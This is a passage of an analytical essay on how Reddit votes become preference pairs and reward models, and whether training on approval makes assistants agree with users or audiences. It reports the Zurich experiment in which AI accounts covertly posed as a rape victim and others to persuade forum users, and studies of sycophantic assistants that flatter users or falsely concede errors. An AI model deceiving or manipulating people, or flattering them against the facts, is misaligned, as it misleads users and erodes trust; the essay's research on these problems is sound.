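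The forum's posters are unusual too, because they have volunteered to be challenged. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) found that they were active in more than twice as many subreddits as users of r/AskReddit, a general question forum. Their comments in social and political subreddits averaged 8.9 points, compared with 10.9 for the r/AskReddit users. This fits Efstratiou's finding that participants score somewhat lower in their home communities.

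Moderators also affect the record of discussions. In a reader comment on Econlib's *Change My View* (2015), a moderator warned that the team removed many contributions at its discretion and that DeltaBot had been broken for weeks.

Despite these problems, deltas seem to record something real. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared about 14,000 posters who had given a delta with about 15,000 who had not. Those who had given one were more likely to join or leave certain political communities in the following year, and were roughly 20 percent more likely to leave r/The_Donald. People who give deltas may just be more changeable in general, but we would not expect this difference if deltas were only a courtesy.

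### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how well AI could persuade people who didn't know they were arguing with it. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments.

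According to their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. A "generic" reply used only the text of the post. A "personalised" reply also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history. A "community aligned" reply came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments that had won deltas.

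In each case the AI wrote 16 drafts, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the accounts usually posted the winning draft about 15 minutes after the original post appeared. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covered only the 478 that were not later deleted.

| Author of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
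|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on delta-winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

All three kinds of AI reply won deltas much more often than people's direct replies. Personal information made little difference. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because it entered early with the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes late and careless comments. However, the researchers report that the result held after they adjusted for timing. The generic and personalised replies also did better than about 96 percent of the forum's experts, meaning frequent commenters who had already won at least 30 deltas.

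The audience also seems to have liked the AI's comments. The accounts earned more than 10,000 karma, or roughly 5.6 points per comment, about twice the average score that Na and DeDeo found on the forum. The comparison is rough because karma doesn't match scores exactly and early direct replies tend to score well whoever writes them.

#### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. The moderators informed users the next month in a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. Some of the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but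 the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

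Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Other critics feared that users would no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

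The critics have the stronger case, because people who ask strangers for counterarguments haven't agreed to be profiled by a machine or lied to about a sexual assault. The researchers' point about disclosure has some merit, since people may react differently when they know they are in a study, but it doesn't explain why the accounts needed false identities.

The ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the researchers did not make them, according to Retraction Watch. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then apologised again, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers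 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The draft summary is therefore the main source for the results, and other researchers can't check them against the data.

#### Later evidence on AI persuasion

The finding that AI can out-argue people no longer depends on this experiment. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, championship debaters and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

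People appear to be much easier to persuade when they have chosen to have an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 participants, Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The posters on r/ChangeMyView had asked for an argument, so the Zurich delta rates probably overstate how much the same comments would persuade people who hadn't.

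#### Why this isn't a test of training on votes

The researchers trained the fine-tuned model on comments that had won deltas, not on comments with high scores. None of the three kinds of reply came from a model they had trained on the audience's votes, so the fine-tuned model's result doesn't show that learning from a community's preferences makes an AI less persuasive.

The effect of training on deltas is unclear because the fine-tuned replies all came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the other replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The training, the choice of models or both could explain the difference between 9 and 17 percent. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly.

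The forum's rules also make it a poor place to look for an AI's tendency to agree with its audience. The AI had to challenge each poster, and the researchers measured whether it succeeded, not whether it took the side the audience favoured. To isolate the effect of votes, researchers could train one copy of a model on high-scoring comments and another on delta-winning comments from the same threads. They could then ask both copies about contested questions and count how often each gives the answer the forum's voters prefer.

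## From vote counts to preference pairs and reward models

A reward model can pick up a community's opinions from votes only if its training data includes dissenting comments as the less-preferred comment in a pair. Whether that happens depends on the rules for turning scores into preference pairs. SHP is a good dataset to examine because its rules are published in detail.

### How Stanford built SHP

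SHP draws on 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each. According to Stanford's documentation, the researchers chose communities where posts ask a question or give an instruction, where readers value helpful answers, and where answers don't rest entirely on personal experience. r/askscience meets that standard, but r/AskAmericans doesn't.

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts from a subreddit, so the makers started with those and searched for 25 posts similar to each. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and dropped edited posts and adult content. Under each post they collected up to 50 top-level comments with a score of at least 2, excluding comments by moderators, deleted users and the original poster.

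Two comments under the same post became a pair only if the higher-scoring one appeared no earlier than the other. The rule is meant to offset the head start that early comments get.

The documentation's list of conditions for a pair reverses this timing rule, stating that the preferred comment A "was written no later than B". This contradicts both the introduction and the definition of the field that records how many seconds after the other comment the preferred one appeared, a value that is always zero or more. The line is almost certainly a mistake, but a developer who followed it to build a similar dataset would collect the pairs that the rule is meant to exclude.

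The rule doesn't correct for herding. Stanford warns that scores are public and that a high score attracts more upvotes, so the labels may differ from what readers would choose without seeing the score. It also warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so their preferences may not match other people's. The documentation doesn't mention agreement voting.

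### What the rules do to dissent

The earlier voting model, with 200 readers, 70 percent of whom hold the majority view, gives an idea of which dissenting comments survive. The table shows the model's average scores for two equally good comments.

| Chance that a reader who disagrees downvotes | Majority comment | Dissenting comment | Ratio of scores | Result under SHP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
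| 10% | 13 | −3 | – | No pair |
| 2% | 17.8 | 8.2 | 2.2 | Possible pair, with dissent as the worse answer |
| 0% | 19 | 11 | 1.7 | Possible pair, with dissent as the worse answer |

A comment that voters push down to −3 is left out of the data, so the reward model learns neither that the opinion is unwelcome nor that anyone holds it. A dissenting comment at 8.2 and a majority comment at 17.8 both pass the cut-off. They form a pair only if the majority comment came later, and the label then marks the dissenting one as the worse answer, even though the two are equally good. This timing rule removes about half of such pairs. At these average scores, the rest all favour the majority, but real scores vary, so some dissenting comments would win.

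The cut-off is also harder for dissenting comments to meet. When 10 percent of those who disagree downvote, a dissenting comment needs nine net upvotes for quality to reach a score of 2, while a majority comment could lose seven net votes for poor quality and still meet the cut-off. The dissenting comments that meet it will tend to be unusually good, but many will still lose to majority comments. One that just reaches 2 would lose to the majority comment at 13, which earned only four net upvotes for quality.

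Heavy downvoting can leave less evidence of a community's opinions in the preference pairs than mild downvoting does. Suppose eight people answer a post with the majority view and two disagree. Before the timing rule is applied, their comments form 45 possible pairs, of which 28 contain two majority comments, one contains both dissenting comments, and 16 contain one of each. If voters push both dissenting comments below a score of 2, only the 28 majority pairs remain. A reward model can learn about clarity, detail and tone from these, but not which view readers favour, and it is hard to predict how it would score a dissenting answer later. If both dissenting comments keep scores of at least 2 but score lower than the rest, up to 16 pairs train the model to prefer a majority comment over a dissenting one.

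Stanford suggests that developers may want to use only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, because these give a stronger signal. Of the pairs in the table, this would keep the one from the community that sometimes downvotes and drop the one from the community that never does. A large ratio can mean that one answer is much better, but it can also mean that most readers held the same view.

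#### Using the size of the gap

SHP records both scores, so developers don't have to treat every label as equally certain. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) illustrates the problem with a thread from the cooking data whose top four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9.

In place of a fixed label, they estimate how likely readers are to prefer the higher-scoring comment:

Estimated preference = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

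where v₁ and v₂ are the two scores and c controls how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from 50 percent. With c = 1, the estimate is 91 percent for 101 against 9, and 52 percent for 15 against 14. When they trained two models on SHP, the change made a large difference to only one. An automated judge preferred LLaMA 7B's answers to those of its starting version 51.8 percent of the time, up from 42.1 percent with ordinary labels. For Pythia 2.8B, the figure rose from 52.9 to 53.4 percent.

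This would reduce the penalty for mild dissent but not remove it. The pair with scores of 17.8 and 8.2 would count as a 67 percent preference for the majority comment, although the right figure for two equally good answers is 50 percent.

The formula also treats scores as if readers had chosen between the two comments, but a reader can upvote both. The score also combines upvotes with downvotes. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, point out that 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes give the same net score as 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes, so a dull comment and a disputed one can have the same score. They try to estimate the split from the share of upvotes on the post above. This estimate is likely to be wrong for a dissenting comment, since readers who all liked a post may disagree about a reply that attacks it.

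### What the pairs are about

Most of SHP covers practical or academic questions. r/askengineers supplies 16 percent of the pairs, and r/askculinary and r/askbaking together 25 percent. Other subreddits cover subjects such as law, physics and pets' health. These communities can have mistaken beliefs, as the cast-iron regulars do, but readers can often check an answer about engineering or baking in a way they can't check a political opinion.

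Voters in these communities don't always side with the person asking. In the thread that Cho and colleagues reproduce, the poster halves the sugar in recipes, asks whether others do the same and wonders why recipes contain so much. In the comment with 101 points, a user explains that sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake. In the comments with 15 and 14 points, users mostly say that they cut the sugar too. Voters may have rewarded the explanation, or they may just prefer sweeter cheesecake. Either way, a reward model trained on this thread would learn to give a higher score to the answer that didn't simply agree with the poster.

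The main exception to the practical and academic pattern is r/ChangeMyView, which supplies 41,646 pairs, or about 11 percent. Under the forum's rules for direct replies, both answers in a typical pair oppose the asker. A reward model can therefore learn from the label which opposing answer the audience prefers, but not to agree with the asker.

Suppose a poster argues that cities need more parks. One reply calls parks a waste of land, and another says that cities should repair existing parks first. An audience that likes parks will probably prefer the second reply, so the preference pair ranks the milder opposition higher. If the poster wants to ban pet dogs, an audience of dog owners may prefer the harshest reply. A reward model trained on both threads could learn to give higher scores to replies that match the audience's views, even though no reply in either thread agrees with the poster.

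### When communities disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers into a probability, shows what happens when a developer combines votes from communities with different beliefs. If voters prefer answer A to answer B in a share p of many similar pairs, training moves the predicted probability toward p, and the gap between the scores settles at

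r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a large community prefers claim Y to its rival in 90 percent of pairs, while a small community prefers Y in only 10 percent. The large community supplies 80 percent of the data. A reward model that can't tell where a pair came from sees Y win in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74 percent of all pairs, so it learns a gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 in favour of Y. A model that can tell the communities apart learns a gap of +2.20 for the large one and −2.20 for the small one.

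The model that can't tell the two communities apart matches 90 percent of the large community's choices but only 10 percent of the small one's. An assistant trained with it would tend to give everyone Y. The better-informed model matches 90 percent in both. Predicting votes better would have made the problem worse, because an assistant trained with this model could give members of each community the claim they already favour, which is the clearest form of audience-directed agreement.

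Real reward models probably fall between these extremes. Even without the subreddit's name, a question often shows where it came from. SHP, for example, expands "CMV" in r/ChangeMyView posts to "Change my view that".

### How well reward models predict votes

Stanford released two reward models called SteamSHP, trained on SHP and on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. The larger one, SteamSHP-XL, has 3 billion parameters and correctly predicted the preferred answer in 72.8 percent of test pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The smaller one has 780 million parameters and was correct on 72.0 percent.

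This accuracy measures agreement with voters, whatever their reasons. Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/askculinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as r/askcarguys. Part of the reason may be that cooking and cars require different knowledge, but the warning suggests that votes don't teach a standard of helpfulness that works everywhere.

Gerard and Volkova (2026) found in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* that they could predict much of the label from how typical an answer is. They pooled SHP's training comments without the labels. For each new question, they found the 150 most similar posts and measured which of two answers more closely resembled the comments under those posts.

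| Subreddit | More typical answer matches the label | SteamSHP-XL matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 61% | 68% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |

In r/AskHistorians, choosing the more typical answer worked nearly as well as a model trained on votes. That could disadvantage dissent, since an unusual answer would tend to lose whether or not it was wrong. But the comparison captures subject, wording and style as well as opinion. It also isn't fully independent of votes, because SHP had excluded comments with scores below 2.

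Gerard and Volkova then used typicality to create preference pairs for communities without labels, including support forums for people with eating disorders. They stress that accepted comments reflect the people most able or willing to take part, and shouldn't count as everyone's consent. If dissenters have left a community, this method would treat their absence as a sign of what its members prefer.

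#### SHP in recent research

Researchers still use SHP. In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) call it "widely used in alignment research" and use it to test a way of steering a model's answers without retraining the model. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses its r/explainlikeimfive comments. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses it for training spread across several participants. That paper correctly explains the timing rule and that the labels come from votes, not designated annotators.

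Other descriptions don't make that distinction clear. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the labels "quality judgements", and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes one response in each pair as "annotated as more helpful by Reddit users". In fact, Reddit users voted on individual comments, and SHP's makers inferred the comparison afterwards.

These are research experiments, so they don't show that any widely used assistant learned from SHP. Stanford does report that Anthropic has said it collected Reddit preferences using a different method but did not release the data.

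### Telling the model which community is voting

*COMPO* (2024), by Kumar, Park and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to teach a model the preferences of particular communities. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, chosen because communities discussing similar subjects might want different answers. The political group, for example, included r/Conservative, r/askaliberal and r/socialism. They used SHP's timing rule, required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score, and kept at most five pairs per thread.

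Kumar and colleagues' method, ComPO, puts the subreddit's name before the question. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the preferred comments, then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained another model the same way, without the names.

Before this, they tested whether the name helped a reward model predict votes. They later had GPT-4 judge which of two generated answers would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit.

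| Subject | Reward model accuracy, no name | Reward model accuracy, with name | ComPO beats DPO without names | ComPO with right name beats wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% |

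Knowing the community raised accuracy from 74 to 90 percent in the example with claim Y, but giving the reward models its name added less than one point in the political subreddits. This may be because few real pairs contrast two communities' beliefs, as in the thread where most pairs were between people who agreed. The question may also have already identified the community. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this second explanation, since ComPO's advantage over DPO was smaller when a classifier could more easily guess the subreddit from the question.

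If most of the subreddits in the data share a belief, a model can learn it without knowing which subreddit the votes came from. So a small gain from the subreddit's name doesn't mean that the models learned few opinions.

The effect is clearer in the generated answers, and using the wrong name hurt most in politics. However, the win rates in politics are not very consistent. ComPO beat DPO 59.7 percent of the time, and DPO beat the model that had only imitated comments without names 58.2 percent of the time. If a single Bradley–Terry scale described the judge's choices, ComPO should have beaten that imitation model about 67 percent of the time, but it did so only 59.9 percent of the time, barely more often than DPO did. The direct comparison between ComPO and DPO may therefore exaggerate how much the names improved the answers.

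Kumar and colleagues also asked people which answer would get more upvotes in eight of the subreddits. The evaluators chose ComPO's answer 46.5 percent of the time and DPO's 37.1 percent, and the rest were ties. The gap was much larger in r/Conservative, at 50.6 to 27.6 percent, but that comparison covered only 29 questions. The evaluators for r/Conservative were conservatives, but across all eight subreddits only 58 percent of evaluators used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally. Agreement among evaluators was modest.

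Kumar and colleagues warn that models like theirs could reinforce echo chambers and marginalise members whose views differ from the majority's. Their data can't represent those members separately, because Reddit publishes only the combined score.

### Learning a tone or learning an opinion

A reward model can learn to prefer a tone, such as confident, detailed answers, or an opinion, such as "never use soap" over "a little soap is fine." Either preference can improve its predictions, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one it has learned.

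#### Opinions learned from text

Models can learn a group's opinions even without votes. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They inferred each user's party from the politicians that user followed. They had each model complete prompts such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and used an automated classifier to measure how positive the completions were.

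The results were checked against a 2020 survey in which Americans rated 30 people and groups. With the best prompt, the models were right an average of 97.3 percent of the time over five runs about which party's supporters gave the higher rating. The most likely next word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "hero" for the Democratic model and "liar" for the Republican one.

The task was easier than that figure suggests. Searching the tweets for people's surnames and measuring the sentiment of the results got 93.3 percent. About two thirds of the generated tweets also appeared word for word in the training data, so the models were often repeating opinions they had memorised. The result is still good evidence that ordinary training on a group's writing can reproduce its opinions. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes using the method to map partisan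 worldviews.

ComPO's answers also express opinions. When someone in r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90 percent of the time, the model without names recommended outlets such as CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, while ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. When a user in r/askaliberal asked about racial profiling at airports, the model without names defended it as pragmatic, but ComPO's answer opposed searching people based on race.

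These differences go well beyond tone. But Kumar and colleagues selected the examples from answers that all their evaluators preferred, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur. ComPO also learned to imitate comments before it learned from preference pairs, so the conservative news list may have come mainly from what conservatives write, as in CommunityLM, rather than how they vote.

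#### Styles and values

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what voters reward. They measured 19 attributes of Reddit comments: nine aspects of style, such as politeness and sarcasm, and ten broad human values, such as tradition and security. They had a large language model rewrite comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the basic content. They used these versions to train small models to recognise each attribute, then trained a reward model to weight the attributes differently in different communities.

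Across 45 subreddits, PrefPalette predicted the higher-scoring comment 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for GPT-4o, which had no training on these votes. The difference is 27 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 46.6 percent improvement, measured relative to GPT-4o's score. Most of the gain came from training on the communities' votes, since a version without the attributes reached 83.7 percent.

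In r/humor, style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3 to 91.8 percent, while value attributes raised it only to 88.6 percent. In r/Conservative, each set raised it from 74.5 to 75.4 percent, and using both gave no further gain, which suggests that the two sets contain much the same information there. Neither set measures opinions on particular issues. For example, two people who both value security can disagree about gun control.

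Voters' preferences also seem to change quickly, or at least to be hard to predict from older data. PrefPalette, trained on data from 2022, fell to 69.3 percent accuracy on comments from January 2023. Li and colleagues caution that upvotes may indicate "localized popularity" more than desirability.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *VASTU* that politeness, at least, is a poor explanation for high scores. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and tested how often various methods ranked a high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one. Ranking comments from least to most toxic was right only 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best model trained separately on each community was right 74 percent of the time, and the same kind of model trained on all of them together was right 73 percent of the time. As with ComPO, information about the community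 added little to a capable model's accuracy once it had the text.

Political subreddits were the most predictable in VASTU. One-sided audiences or a recognisable style of political comment could explain this, and Goyal and colleagues didn't label which side each comment took. They also note that visibility, timing and herding affect the scores.

#### A test that separates the two

PrefPalette's rewriting method could separate tone from opinion if researchers changed the opinion instead of the style. For the cast-iron question, they could write a salt answer and a soap answer, each in a confident and a hesitant version, with the same length and level of detail. A reward model might then give these invented scores:

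| Answer | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Use salt, never soap | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A little soap is fine | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In this example, confidence adds 0.6 to the score whichever advice the answer gives, and recommending salt adds 1.1 whatever the tone. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give a 75 percent chance that voters prefer the salt answer when the tone is the same. Researchers could compare this model with a copy trained on the same threads with the preference labels shuffled. If recommending salt added only 0.2 in that copy, the remaining 0.9 would be an opinion learned from the votes.

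## Whether training on approval teaches assistants to agree

A reward model that has picked up a community's opinions affects people only once developers use it to train an assistant. Most research on this final stage concerns sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with a user it should correct. The usual explanation is that people who compare answers prefer the ones that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices scores agreement highly, and an assistant trained to earn high scores agrees more often.

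The same explanation would work for audience-directed agreement if voters replaced users. However, recent studies have weakened its simple version, and very little of the evidence comes from votes.

### Evidence that raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the usual source for this explanation, although it credits the hypothesis to earlier work by Cotra and by Perez and colleagues. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to have written it. They also backed down when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

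To find out whether human choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference between the two scores split into 23 parts.

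The fitted formula predicted 71.3 percent of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Raters rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently one of the most predictive features, but its effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56 percent of the time against an otherwise identical one.

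Sharma and colleagues then searched for answers that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored highly. As they searched harder, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The best-scoring answers were less truthful than those the same reward model favoured when prompted to prefer truth. The original evidence therefore supported the modest claim that human choices are one of several causes of sycophancy.

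People may also be poor at noticing when agreement harms them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again. In their own experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers were even). Only 5.9 percent of those who worked with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found it, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule. The ordinary chatbot still made people more confident, so a user who hadn't found the rule might well give the conversation a thumbs-up.

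### How training can amplify a small preference

A 6-point advantage sounds too small to matter, but training can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the standard goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour. An assistant that meets this goal perfectly gives each answer with a probability proportional to

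(probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Now divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Rearranged, the researchers' result is

Odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers the assistant might have given before training, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. Training increases sycophancy if m₁ is larger than m₀ and reduces it if m₁ is smaller.

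Sharma and colleagues' upper figure can illustrate the size of the effect. A 56 percent chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. If every agreeing answer earns 0.24 more than every correction, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of training (β) | Assistant that agreed 30% of the time before | Assistant that agreed 1% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.3% |
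| 5 | 59% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 83% | 10% |

The strengths are invented, and real training only approximates the formula. Still, the table shows that a preference barely visible in any one pair can come to dominate an assistant's answers, and that an assistant that rarely agreed with mistakes before training is much better protected against this.

Average rewards don't always predict whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, nine out of ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth gets 3 because it is charming. Corrections have the higher average, and training at a strength of 0.5 makes agreement less common. At a strength of 1, however, m₁ is 2.91 and m₀ is 2.72, so agreement becomes more common. The increase in the charming answer outweighs the decline in the other agreeing answers.

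#### From raters' choices to rewards

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward for agreement to the raters' choices. A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreement gets a higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over these pairs is above zero, where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer.

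This condition differs from a simple majority because strong disapproval of a few agreeing answers can outweigh a mild preference for many others. For example, 60 percent of raters might prefer the agreeing answer in nine of ten such pairs, but only 1 percent in the tenth, perhaps because that answer endorses something dangerous. The average log-odds of preferring agreement would then be −0.09, so corrections would earn slightly more reward.

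To see how often real rewards favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions from datasets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Corrections scored higher on most of the rest, which suggests that the reward models have not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

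The direction of the gap did predict how sycophancy changed when the researchers had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

#### Applying the result to an audience

The first part of this mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, not just agreement with the user. If answers that share the cast-iron regulars' view tend to earn higher rewards, training will teach the assistant to give that view to everyone who asks about pans.

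Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with the user because they find it supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief and prefer to see it confirmed. The researchers therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If they are right, training on Reddit votes, few of which come from the person who asked, should produce less sycophancy toward the user than training on users' own ratings, but no less agreement with the voters.

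#### A penalty for agreement

The researchers' proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with the constant reward gap, λ is 0.24 at every strength, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves the assistant agreeing 30 percent of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that prevents an increase. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there.

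They did not train an assistant with the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty from each answer's score before choosing the best of several answers. To use the penalty, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. An assistant could also learn to exploit the detector's errors, for instance by agreeing through hints and selective emphasis.

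The penalty would not correct for an audience's mistakes. If a newcomer correctly believes that a little soap is harmless, an answer that forbids soap contradicts the newcomer and so incurs no penalty, however much the regulars like it.

### Ratings from three different groups

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, is the best test of whether people prefer agreeable answers. It compared human choices in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers in the role of the user. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compared answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries chose among four answers.

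A language model rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. For each dataset, the researchers compared how often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user and how often they chose the one that agreed less. In HH-RLHF, people chose the answer that agreed more in 35.5 percent of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally.

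| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. If a user rightly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, raters should prefer the answer that confirms it. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF well, since the gap there nearly disappears for invalid moral claims, but it fits Chatbot Arena poorly, since its largest gap in the table is for those claims. Visitors to the site seem to have preferred answers that excused them or endorsed their mistaken judgements of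 other people.

Much therefore depends on who rates the answers and what instructions developers give them. The researchers point out that Chatbot Arena's voters may choose whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more carefully about values. But the researchers didn't vary the raters and instructions separately, and the three datasets contain different questions and answers, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain.

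A reward model could learn to reward agreement itself, even from examples where agreeing was appropriate. If most users in a dataset are right, the model can predict their choices fairly well this way without checking the facts. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing valid and invalid claims before training. They examined the labels but did not train a model on them.

#### AI judges and user profiles

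In a separate experiment, the same researchers did train a model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

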